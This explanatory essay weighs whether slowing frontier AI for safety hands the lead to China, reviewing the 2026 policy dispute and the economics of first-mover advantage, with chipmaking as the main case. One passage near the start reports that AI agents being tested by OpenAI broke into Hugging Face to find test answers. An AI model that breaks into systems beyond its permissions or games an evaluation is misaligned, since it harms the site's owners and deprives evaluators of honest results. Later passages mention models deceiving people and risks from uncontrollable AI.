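# First-Mover Advantage, Safety Regulation and the Case For and Against Slowing Frontier AI

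## The argument that slowing AI gives away the lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Proposals to slow its development so that safety work can keep up go back at least to 2023. A common objection is that a country that slows down, or imposes heavy safety rules on its AI companies, gives its lead to a country that does neither. The objection is based on the economics of capital-intensive industries, where firms must spend very large sums on plant, equipment and development before they sell anything. Its proponents expect whoever builds at scale first in such an industry to stay ahead, and they cite chipmaking, aircraft and large computing platforms.

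The objection moved to the centre of American politics in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that in July a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while the developer OpenAI was testing them. The agents were looking for answers to the test, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Under "pacing", as Amodei uses the word, companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm it. The last of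 his plan's three steps was to attempt coordination with China, and he maintained that coordinated pacing would not make the United States lose commercial advantage or its lead. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him, as the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The Trump administration has argued that slowing AI would let China take the lead. On 14 September, President Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres (Zee News, *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the case more starkly, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit,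 *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, predicted that the Chinese would race ahead if America paused all development (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). By early October, Bessent had softened his position slightly. He criticised "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

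### The objection, premise by premise

None of these officials laid out the argument step by step, and a slogan like Trump's could fit several arguments. A complete version needs five premises.

1. In capital-intensive industries, early scale creates a lasting lead.
2. Frontier AI is such an industry.
3. Safety rules impose costs or delays large enough to matter.
4. What a regulated leader loses goes to less constrained rivals.
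5. Losing the lead is worse than the risk that slowing would avoid.

If all five hold, a leader should not slow down. The first two depend on what kind of business a frontier developer runs. It buys compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models), pays researchers and gathers data, and uses these to train a model. It then runs copies of the model for customers, who pay by subscription or by the token, the small unit of data that a model reads and writes. Some developers, notably Chinese ones, instead publish the model for anyone to download. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, accordingly divides the race into compute, models and applications. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

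Suppose a developer spends $1 billion before launch, with $300 million going to chips and $700 million to salaries, electricity and trial runs. This is its fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers arrive. If the developer gave up, it could resell the chips for $200 million. The other $800 million is its sunk cost, which is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. The marginal cost, of serving one more customer for a year, is $60 for electricity and rented computing. The fixed cost works out to $100 per customer with ten million customers and $1,000 with one million. At a price of $240 a year, each customer brings in $180 more than the marginal cost, so the larger developer recovers its $1 billion within the year, while the smaller one recovers only $180 million.

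Because the $800 million is sunk, the large developer does better to keep selling at any price comfortably above $60 than to close. A newcomer that has not yet spent anything may stay out, since in a price war it would never earn back its own billion. That would be a first-mover advantage, which is a gain from entering or scaling up before rivals rather than from being better at the work. Those who expect an AI lead to last add that customers find it hard to switch once a model is built into the software they use, and that American export controls keep the best chips from China.

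The argument assumes that complying with rules takes both money and time. A test that costs $10 million per model would add $1 per customer at the large developer above and $10 at the small one. The government's side worries more about the delay. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposed body that would test and approve models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also suspected regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control.

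Slowing the leader helps rivals only if they keep up their own speed and can turn the extra time into a better model or more customers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, disputes the common intuition that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead. It argues that Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones closely. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability cheaply.

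The officials defend the final premise in two ways. Sacks told CBS News that fears of a threat to humanity were overblown and that companies could manage the risks. If he is right, slowing AI avoids little harm, and even a modest loss would outweigh that benefit. Bessent instead treats the loss as enormous. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a House committee, three days after the essay, that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology. On his view, someone could accept much of what safety advocates say about the danger and still oppose slowing.

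The argument's premises are in some tension, because a lead that early scale protects for years should survive a delay of a few months. A defender could reply that the contest is still open and that the lasting advantage will go to whoever pulls ahead in the next few years. A defender could also say that AI systems that help build their successors will turn a small gap into a large one. With either reply, the argument depends less on the history of older industries and more on a forecast about AI.

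### Abiri's reconstruction

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) criticizes a closely related argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling safety oversight will deliver security through dominance in AI, and argues that this belief makes strategic sense only if three assumptions all hold.

| Abiri's name | His definition | Premise it matches |
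|---|---|---|
| Durable Lead | A temporary burst of deregulated speed can become "a long-lasting technological gap that rivals cannot quickly erase or leap-frog" | Early scale creates a lasting lead, and AI is an industry where it does |
| Low Drag | Licensing, compulsory adversarial testing and disclosure rules "impose costs or delays large enough to matter in the race"; removing them brings a real gain in speed | Safety rules cost enough to matter |
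| Net Security Benefit | Reaching the frontier first brings security advantages greater than the vulnerabilities that fast, lightly governed deployment creates | Losing the lead is worse than the risk avoided |

"Low Drag" is Abiri's name for a claim he attacks, that rules slow developers a great deal. The name presumably refers to the low drag that deregulation promises, but it is easy to misread as the claim that rules slow developers only a little, which is close to Abiri's own view. He also calls the last assumption "Net Strategic Benefit" in the heading of the part that discusses it, with the same meaning.

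His version differs from the five premises in two ways. He asks what a country gains by removing rules, whereas the autumn dispute was about what it loses by adding them. He also has no separate premise about who gains the lost ground. He addresses this while discussing drag, noting that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023 and that they delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. The question deserves its own premise because a rival with rules of its own is less alarming than an unconstrained one.

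Abiri holds that all three assumptions fail, but he allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. So someone could drop the claim that the lead would last and still defend speed, provided the temporary lead came at the right moment.

### The case for slowing from in front

The argument on the other side has premises too. Its advocates seldom list them, and they do not all rely on the same ones.

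- A. The time that slowing buys has a good use.
- B. Racing makes competitors careless, and the resulting danger reaches all of them.
- C. A competitor with a secure lead can spend part of it on safety and still be ahead.
- D. A rule that binds every competitor at once need not change who is ahead.

Amodei agrees with past critics that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, which left safety researchers little to study. He thinks current models give them more to study. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

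Abiri's central argument is that when countries drop safeguards to outrun each other, they all end up exposed to the same cyberattacks, engineered diseases and, eventually, uncontrollable AI systems. If that is so, a country can keep its lead and still suffer the catastrophe, which changes the comparison between losing the lead and running the risk.

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead matters for safety as well as military power. He opposes a Chinese victory because he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to bring a decisive military advantage. But he considers a tight race the most dangerous situation of all, since neither side would have time for caution, so every month of lead helps. A developer three months ahead could spend perhaps three months on extra testing without falling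 behind.

Amodei and Trump's officials agree on much of this. In a paper on how AI leadership might stand in 2028, Anthropic insists that democracies must lead and describes their advantage in compute as substantial. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake. They disagree over what a lead is for. Bessent wants to extend it, while Amodei is willing to give up some of it to slow down. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* finds an unresolved tension in Amodei's position, since he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

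The case for slowing is also divided over how durable leads in AI are. A country can use its lead to slow down only if the lead is fairly large and lasts, so anyone who relies on premise C accepts something close to the claim that leads in AI are durable. Abiri rejects that claim. If rivals catch up within months whatever the leader does, it has little lead to use, and Abiri's argument has to rest on the shared danger and on common rules.

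### Three things called slowing

People on both sides use "slowing" for at least three different measures, and the objection does not apply equally to all of them.

Added safety duties, such as compulsory tests, disclosure and evaluators inside the company, are the mildest way to slow AI. They slow a developer only as a side effect, by taking staff, compute and time. A compulsory wait before release also belongs in this group, but ChinaTalk observes that holding back a finished model does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company. It delays customers' access to the model, and it also delays rivals who would have learned from its release.

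A delay by one company need not shrink the United States' lead. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The rivals best placed to benefit are other frontier developers, several of them American, so Anthropic can lose ground without the United States losing any. Sacks had no objection to this kind of slowing. In a 13 September post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told OpenAI and Anthropic, "Go ahead," adding that they set the frontier themselves and needed no law to slow it.

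Most people picture a pause as a limit on all developers, but "all" may mean all American developers or all developers anywhere. Amodei regards regulating every American frontier company as the most effective method, because it also covers unwilling companies. His November proposals include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The warning about China best fits a national limit of this kind, which could leave the order among American companies unchanged while China gained on all of them.

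A worldwide limit would bind China as well. Alexander points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and that even the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for an enforceable treaty that includes China. The prediction that China will race ahead would not apply if China signed such a treaty and kept to it. But Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to sign, and it is unclear whether anyone could check that it was complying.

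## How scale and experience protect an early leader

Early scale can protect a leader through several mechanisms, each of which depends on different conditions. A firm that makes more of a product may learn to make it more cheaply. A market may have room for only a few firms to recover their sunk costs, and an early builder may fill that room before others enter. Heavy spending on quality may shut out smaller rivals, and customers may find it hard to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of several decades of research, recommends being suspicious of any claimed first-mover advantage that lacks a plausible mechanism. The premise that early scale creates a lasting lead calls for the same scrutiny, since it may hold for one mechanism and fail for another.

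### Learning by doing

Firms often get better at making a product by making it. In a chip factory, experience raises the yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that a manufacturer may have to discard as much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output, but less than 10 percent once it has experience. The same machines and staff then produce many more working chips, so each one costs less.

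Economists describe this with a learning curve:

c(Q) = c₁ · Q^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

Q is the firm's cumulative output, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and c(Q) is the cost of the latest. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32, and a cost of $100 falls to $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. Each doubling takes twice as much output as the one before, so most of the savings come early.

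Suppose two firms both have this learning rate. The follower has made one million chips, and its latest chip costs $100 to make. The leader has made four million, which puts it two doublings ahead, so its latest chip costs $64 to make. At a price of $80, the leader would earn $16 on each chip and the follower would lose $20.

That calculation assumes that neither firm learns from the other. In practice there are spillovers, in which knowledge gained by one firm or country lowers the costs or speeds the progress of another. Suppose each firm learns one third as much from a chip its rival makes as from one of its own. The follower's effective experience is then 1 + 4/3, or 2.33 million chips, and the leader's is 4 + 1/3, or 4.33 million, so the leader has less than twice the follower's experience instead of four times as much.

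| Illustration | Follower's cost | Leader's cost | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | $100 | $64 | 36% |
| One-third spillovers | $76 | $62 | 18% |

Both firms gain from the spillovers, but the follower gains far more because it has more to copy.

The gap also narrows if the follower merely matches the leader's output from now on. Even without spillovers, once each firm has made another 20 million chips, their totals are 24 million and 21 million, and the leader's costs are only about 4 percent lower. A head start therefore fades unless the leader keeps outselling the follower. Its lower costs may let it do that, since it can cut its price, win more customers and gain still more experience, and the case for a lasting lead depends on this loop.

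### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

Irwin and Klenow wrote when many Americans feared that Japan's lead in memory chips would become permanent. The worry was that American firms would lack the production experience to compete in each new generation of chips, much like the present worry about China. To test this, Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on 32 firms that sold DRAM (dynamic random access memory, a computer's working memory) between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chip, each with four times the capacity of the one before.

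They had no figures for the firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's share of sales. They assumed that firms compete by choosing how much to produce, which implies that a firm with a larger share has lower costs. A firm with 18 percent of the market, for example, would have costs about 10 percent below the price, after allowing for the future savings that today's output brings. They then estimated how much of each firm's experience came from its own output, from other firms in its country and from firms abroad.

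Learning rates averaged 20 percent and ranged from 10 to 27 percent, somewhat below the 28 percent usually quoted in the industry. A firm learned about three times as much from each additional chip it made as from one made by another firm. Whether the other firm was domestic or foreign made no clear difference, and Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest. But a typical firm's rivals had together made more than three times as many chips as it had, so it learned more in total from their production than from its own.

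Experience with one generation of chips substantially helped firms make the next in only two of the seven cases, the moves from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms with no earlier experience entered the market for 64K chips, while five others left. Because each generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country that promoted its chipmakers might not enjoy the gains for long.

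An early leader can invest profits from one product generation in the next, even when its know-how doesn't carry over. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung led several successive generations of DRAM by reinvesting the high profits it earned in each one before competitors arrived. This advantage lasts only as long as the firm keeps getting the timing and design right.

The 20 percent figure is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Cumulative output rises over time, so general technological progress can look like learning from production. When Irwin and Klenow controlled for a steady time trend, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the rate for 1M chips fell from 18 percent to about 1 percent and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19 to 31 percent.

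In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues put the rate at about 22 percent for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They also find that a foundry's experience with one technology lowers its costs in others. This favours an established leader more than the DRAM results do, though the comparison is loose because a foundry runs several processes at once, while DRAM generations replace each other. Like Irwin and Klenow, they find strong spillovers across borders, and they suggest that these travel through shared customers, suppliers and technology agreements. Firms can therefore restrict them. Goldberg and colleagues offer this as a reason why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of other Asian economies, which had better access to foreign technology. The leader and its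 government thus have some control over the spillover, which the worked example sets at one-third.

In other industries, costs fall more slowly with experience. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a learning rate of 9.2 percent for electric-car batteries, after separating out general technical progress, economies of scale and the price of materials. At that rate, a firm that has produced four times as much as its rival has costs only 18 percent lower, even if none of its learning spills over to the rival. Experience also does not always favour the firm that started first. China tied its electric-car subsidies to the use of domestic batteries, and *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), credits this rule with helping BYD and CATL to scale up quickly. Their costs then fell faster than those of international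 rivals such as Panasonic and Samsung.

A firm may not learn much from volume alone either. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) attributes the learning curve to engineers' deliberate work on yields rather than to output itself. Hatch and Mowery also find that a firm loses some knowledge when it moves a new process from the development site to the factory. A new process also draws engineers away from the old ones, which then improve more slowly. A leader that must keep introducing new technology faces both problems repeatedly.

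### When firms forget

The learning curve treats experience as permanent, but workers leave, suppliers close and routines lapse. A simple way to include forgetting is to let a fixed share of a firm's experience vanish each year:

experience next year = (1 − d) × experience this year + output this year

Suppose d is 20 percent and the leader starts three million chips ahead. If the two firms produce equal amounts from then on, the lead shrinks to just under one million within five years. In the long run, a firm's experience settles at its yearly output divided by d, so a firm that makes one million chips a year ends up with five million chips' worth of experience, no matter when it began. Lanier Benkard found this kind of forgetting in aircraft production in a study published in 2000.

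*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2007) shows that forgetting can make a leader's position more secure. In its model, two firms compete for each sale, which adds to the winner's know-how and keeps the loser from renewing its own. A leader may therefore cut its price sharply to stop a rival from gaining ground, and the rival forgets in the meantime. If the leader competes less aggressively, forgetting makes its lead less secure. Depending on how quickly firms learn and forget, the industry may end up with two similar firms or one dominant firm. Sometimes both outcomes are possible with identical technology, and the result depends on how each firm expects the other to behave.

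### Sunk costs and room for few firms

Even a firm that learns nothing from experience may be safe if the market can't support many competitors. In a standard model, customers spend a fixed total S on a product over its life, and N identical firms choose how much to make. Each firm earns S/N² before subtracting its entry cost, F. Firms enter until the next one couldn't recover F, so the market supports about √(S/F) firms.

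If S is $9 billion and F is $1 billion, three firms can each earn back exactly what they spent. A fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to about $0.56 billion. The incumbents would not leave, because the $1 billion each has spent is already sunk, so the fourth firm stays out.

This protection requires an entry cost that is large compared with the market and cannot be recovered. It weakens if newcomers can rent equipment, resell it or copy the product cheaply. In the example, a fourth firm would enter if imitation brought its entry cost down to $0.5 billion. Market growth also weakens the protection, because a market four times as large has room for six firms instead of three. The model explains why an industry has few leaders but not which firms they are, so the leaders could still change every ten years.

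### Capacity built to keep rivals out

An incumbent may be able to fill the market deliberately. In 1977 Michael Spence proposed that a firm could deter entry by building more capacity than it needed. If a newcomer arrived, the firm would use the spare capacity to raise output, and the price would collapse. Avinash Dixit objected in 1980 that the newcomer can ignore this threat if carrying it out would hurt the incumbent as well. In his model, capacity deters entry only if the incumbent would want to use it after the newcomer came in.

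Suppose a product's price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units sold, in millions. Capacity costs $30 per unit, production costs another $10 per unit, and a newcomer must spend $200 million to enter. If the leader and the newcomer build at the same time, each sells 20 million units at $60. The newcomer earns $400 million after capacity and production costs, twice its entry cost.

If the incumbent builds first, with a plant for 32 million units, its $30 per unit is already spent. An extra unit then costs it only $10, so it does best to run the whole plant whether or not anyone enters. The newcomer's best reply would be to sell 14 million units at $54, but the $196 million it would earn falls just short of its entry cost, so it stays out. With no rival in prospect, the incumbent would have built for 30 million units, so deterring entry takes only two million more, and it sells all of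 them. A plant for 45 million would deter no better than one for 40 million, because the incumbent would leave the last five million units of capacity idle if the newcomer came.

The incumbent's position in this example is fragile. If it could resell the plant at full price, it would not be committed to using it and would cut back when a rival appeared. Entry would also become profitable if a new process lowered the newcomer's total unit cost from $40 to $35, or if a government unexpectedly paid $10 million of the entry cost. Strategies like this also seem uncommon. Lieberman studied 38 chemical products in the 1980s and found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. Firms can instead try to secure scarce materials or good locations first, but Lieberman judges in his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) that this seldom brings a large advantage in practice.

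### Quality spending that grows with the market

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why market growth does not let more firms into some industries, as it eventually would if sunk costs were fixed. A firm has to pay for a basic plant, but it chooses how much to spend on research or advertising to make customers prefer its product. Sutton calls these chosen costs endogenous because they arise from competition among the firms rather than from the technology alone.

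They grow because a firm pays for an improvement once and earns from it on every sale. Suppose a $300 million research project would win a firm an extra 10 percent of the market. In a $1 billion market, the project would bring in at most $100 million and lose money. In a $10 billion market, it would bring in up to $1 billion, so every leading firm has a reason to undertake something like it. Newcomers must then match the higher spending, and the market can grow tenfold without making room for more firms. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated where firms advertised little, but even large markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

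The mechanism works only if customers broadly agree on which product is better and will switch to get it, and if one investment can serve the whole market. If customers want different things, or each use requires separate research, smaller firms can survive in niches.

Sutton's argument is about how many firms can survive, and it provides little reason to expect the current leader to stay ahead. Lieberman and Montgomery note that a pioneer is easiest to overtake when products improve quickly and customers rank quality in the same way, because a newcomer with a better product can attract nearly everyone. Spending on quality escalates under similar conditions. Even in an industry that is very expensive to enter, the leader can therefore be at serious risk of being overtaken, as long as at least one rival can afford the next round of spending.

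### Customers who find it costly to leave

A leader may keep its customers even when a rival matches its product. Customers have trained their staff, bought compatible equipment or signed long contracts, and they would have to pay some of those costs again if they switched. If switching costs a customer $120 and the customer expects to stay with the new supplier for two years, an equally good rival must charge at least $60 a year less to win the customer.

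Switching costs protect an early leader only if it signs up a large part of the market before rivals arrive and the cost of moving stays high compared with the gain from a better product. Fast growth makes the first condition harder to meet, since most of next year's customers have not yet chosen a supplier. Common standards and conversion tools undermine the second by making it easier to switch. The leader's own pricing can also let a rival in. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro showed in 1988 that a firm with many locked-in customers may prefer to charge them a high price rather than cut it to compete for new customers, who then go to the entrant.

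Network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, resemble switching costs but depend on what other customers do. A study of 45 office products and consumer durables, which Lieberman and Montgomery summarise, found that strong network effects on the whole shortened pioneers' survival, but lengthened it for larger pioneers and for more radical or technically advanced products. A possible explanation is that network effects favour whichever product becomes the standard, and the pioneer has to commit to a design before anyone knows which product that will be.

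### How pioneers have fared

Going first has costs of its own. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, the paper that made the term popular, list four advantages of arriving late:

- Followers can use what the pioneer paid for, such as research and the education of customers.
- They can wait until it is clearer which technology works and what customers want.
- A break in technology may give them a new way in.
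- The incumbent may be slow to adapt, because it has money tied up in old plant or does not want to undercut its own products.

Copying an innovation is often quick and cheaper than developing it. A 2012 review cites Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent, and duplicated 60 percent of such innovations within four years. Across 46 major innovations, the average time before the first competitor arrived fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–86.

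Being first to market probably helps less than surveys of businesses once suggested. Those surveys put pioneers' average market share at about 30 percent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the surveys had missed pioneers that failed, and that some successful firms had come to believe wrongly that they were first. They used articles and books written while each market was young to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories. Of these pioneers, 47 percent had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand had ended. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, counting failures as zero, and only 11 percent of them still led their markets. Later entrants overtook MITS, which sold personal computers six years before IBM, and Chux, which sold disposable diapers eleven years before Pampers.

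Golder and Tellis also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Only 8 percent had failed, and 53 percent still led. On average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, though only five years after it in markets that began after the Second World War. According to Golder and Tellis, these firms stood out because they committed large resources to building the market.

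| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading | 11% | 53% |

These results weaken the idea that being first is enough, but they arguably support the claim that being first *at scale* brings a lasting lead. However, Golder and Tellis identified early leaders by their success in the growth years, which biases the comparison in their favor. Those firms' later success may reflect better products or management as much as early size. Most of the categories are consumer goods, from chewing gum to video recorders, and few needed investment close to that of a chip factory. The results also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying.

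A large market share may not mean large profits, either. In *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), Boulding and Christen confirm that pioneers do well with customers, but find that pioneers also have higher costs, which make them less profitable than followers in the long run. Their initial profit advantage lasted 12 to 14 years. If pioneers kept what they learned to themselves, the learning curve would instead predict lower long-run costs for them.

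Whether an early start helps also depends on how new the product is. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared pioneers with early followers in industrial goods. The 184 pioneers in markets that grew out of small improvements to existing products survived at significantly higher rates than the followers, but the 55 pioneers in markets for really new products had no such advantage.

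Technical change can remove an advantage that has lasted for years. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators, an industry with heavy sunk costs and customers on contracts. The companies that pioneered second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits than their followers, but lost both advantages when third-generation networks arrived.

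## TSMC and the turnover of leaders in chipmaking

People who expect early scale to bring a lasting lead often cite Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, followed by Samsung with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to data from the research firm TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures exclude memory chips and the processors that Intel makes for itself. TSMC's hold on AI hardware is even stronger. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that every leading AI chip still goes through its factories.

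TSMC came late to chipmaking, but it was the first company to specialise in making other firms' chips. American firms had been selling integrated circuits for about 25 years when it opened, and the company needed another three decades to overtake the best of them. TSMC is now very hard to displace in contract chipmaking.

### A late start with borrowed technology

In the mid-1970s, Taiwan's government began preparing for a chip industry by setting up a public pilot plant with the American company RCA. Goldberg and colleagues write that the state took on all the risk of this early research, then passed the results to private firms through licences and spin-offs. One of the spin-offs was TSMC, which started production in 1987. Its founder, Morris Chang, had once run the chip business at Texas Instruments and moved to Taiwan to head ITRI, the state's industrial research institute.

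Chang had trouble finding investors. Texas Instruments and Intel declined, according to the trade site AnySilicon, before the Dutch company Philips agreed to contribute money, production technology and patent licences. The government took 48.3 percent of the company and Philips about 27.5 percent, and officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families and firms to buy the rest. Accounts of the amount raised differ. TechInsights puts the first round at $48 million and the total by the end of 1988 at $282 million, while Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) gives a starting capital of $145 million.

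TSMC made its first chips in a plant leased from ITRI. SemiWiki places its technology two process generations behind that of the established manufacturers. (A process generation, or node, is one step in the shrinking of circuits. Its name, such as 7 nm, once gave the size of the smallest features in nanometres but is now mostly a label.)

TSMC's novelty was its business model, which was to make chips for other companies and sell none of its own. Most chip companies then designed and manufactured their own products, and a designer without a factory had to buy spare capacity from a company that might also be a competitor. SemiWiki estimates that starting a chip company in the mid-1980s cost $5–10 million without a factory and $50–100 million with one. Designers could give TSMC their plans without helping a rival, and each new design firm brought it more volume. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial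 Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) adds that a 1995 trade agreement on intellectual property made designers less afraid that their secrets would reach a manufacturer's other clients.

Ten years after its founding, TSMC still was not a technical leader. Shang-Yi Chiang, who became its head of research in 1997, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that a leading conference barely looked at papers from the company. Chiang came from Hewlett-Packard, which had tried contract manufacturing without much success. A Hewlett-Packard team had once visited TSMC, counted its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, and found a productivity gap of about 50 percent in TSMC's favour. TSMC was evidently good at running factories well before it had the best technology.

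### How Intel fell behind

Intel was ahead for most of this time. Its 22 nm process, in production from about 2011, was the most advanced in the world and the first to use FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that waste less power. Other manufacturers followed in 2014 and 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* (2026). Intel's next process, 14 nm, was a year late because too few of the chips worked, and the first version of its 10 nm process failed. TSMC began mass production of its comparable 7 nm process in 2018, when Intel still could not make 10 nm chips in quantity, and most observers think TSMC took the lead around then.

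Intel kept its lead at first despite losing time. It was two or three years ahead at 22 nm, and although its 14 nm process was a year late, it still packed transistors more densely than its rivals' 14 and 16 nm processes. Intel fell behind when its 10 nm process was held up for several years while TSMC kept advancing. These delays came from engineering failures rather than rules, but they suggest that a leader can stay ahead after a delay shorter than its lead, at least once.

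Intel's sales did not collapse when it lost its technical lead, either. Bown and Wang rank it as the largest chip company by revenue in 2000, 2010 and 2020. It now wants to make chips for other companies too, which puts it in the newcomer's position. Hindustan Times' *Intel stock falls 2.85%* reports that Intel's manufacturing arm lost $2.09 billion on revenue of $5.77 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down from a loss of $3.17 billion a year earlier. In November its chief executive announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production, and put the yield at roughly 70 percent. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that he announced this from a conference stage and that Intel has not named the customer.

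### The succession in memory chips

Intel's decline fits a longer pattern. Bown and Wang list the ten largest chip companies by sales, across all kinds of chip, at ten-year intervals. Sorted by home country, the lists look like this:

| Year | Largest firm | American | Japanese | Korean | Taiwanese | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Texas Instruments | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990 | NEC | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
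| 2000 | Intel | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | Intel | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | Intel | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only Texas Instruments and Intel appear in all five. Four of the seven American firms in 2020 (Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple) had no chip factories, so the American recovery owed much to contract manufacturers like TSMC.

Texas Instruments deliberately pursued scale early, but that was not enough to keep it in the lead. Chang ran its integrated-circuit business in the late 1960s. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he describes working with the Boston Consulting Group on prices that followed the learning curve. The company cut prices every quarter, even when the market did not demand it, and its integrated-circuit business became the largest and most profitable in the world. Then the industry moved to MOS, a different type of transistor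 in which Texas Instruments had almost no position. It caught up, largely through memory chips, but by 1990 it had dropped to sixth place.

Japanese firms rose mainly through memory chips, and Bown and Wang give several reasons. A government-backed project let them pool research between 1976 and 1979. They belonged to conglomerates that used many chips themselves. They could also borrow from affiliated banks to keep building during slumps, which American firms could not match.

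The Korean firms that displaced Japanese chipmakers began with foreign technology and subsidised credit. The American company Micron licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s, and Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985. Japanese firms shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors. Withholding technology did not protect them, because the Koreans could turn to American partners. By 2000 Samsung was the world's second-largest chip company. Samsung, SK Hynix (Hyundai's successor) and Micron now make nearly all DRAM.

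Still, Japan's lead lasted roughly a decade and Intel's lasted longer. If the next few years settle the contest in AI, as some expect, a lead of either length would be long enough to decide it.

### What part regulation played

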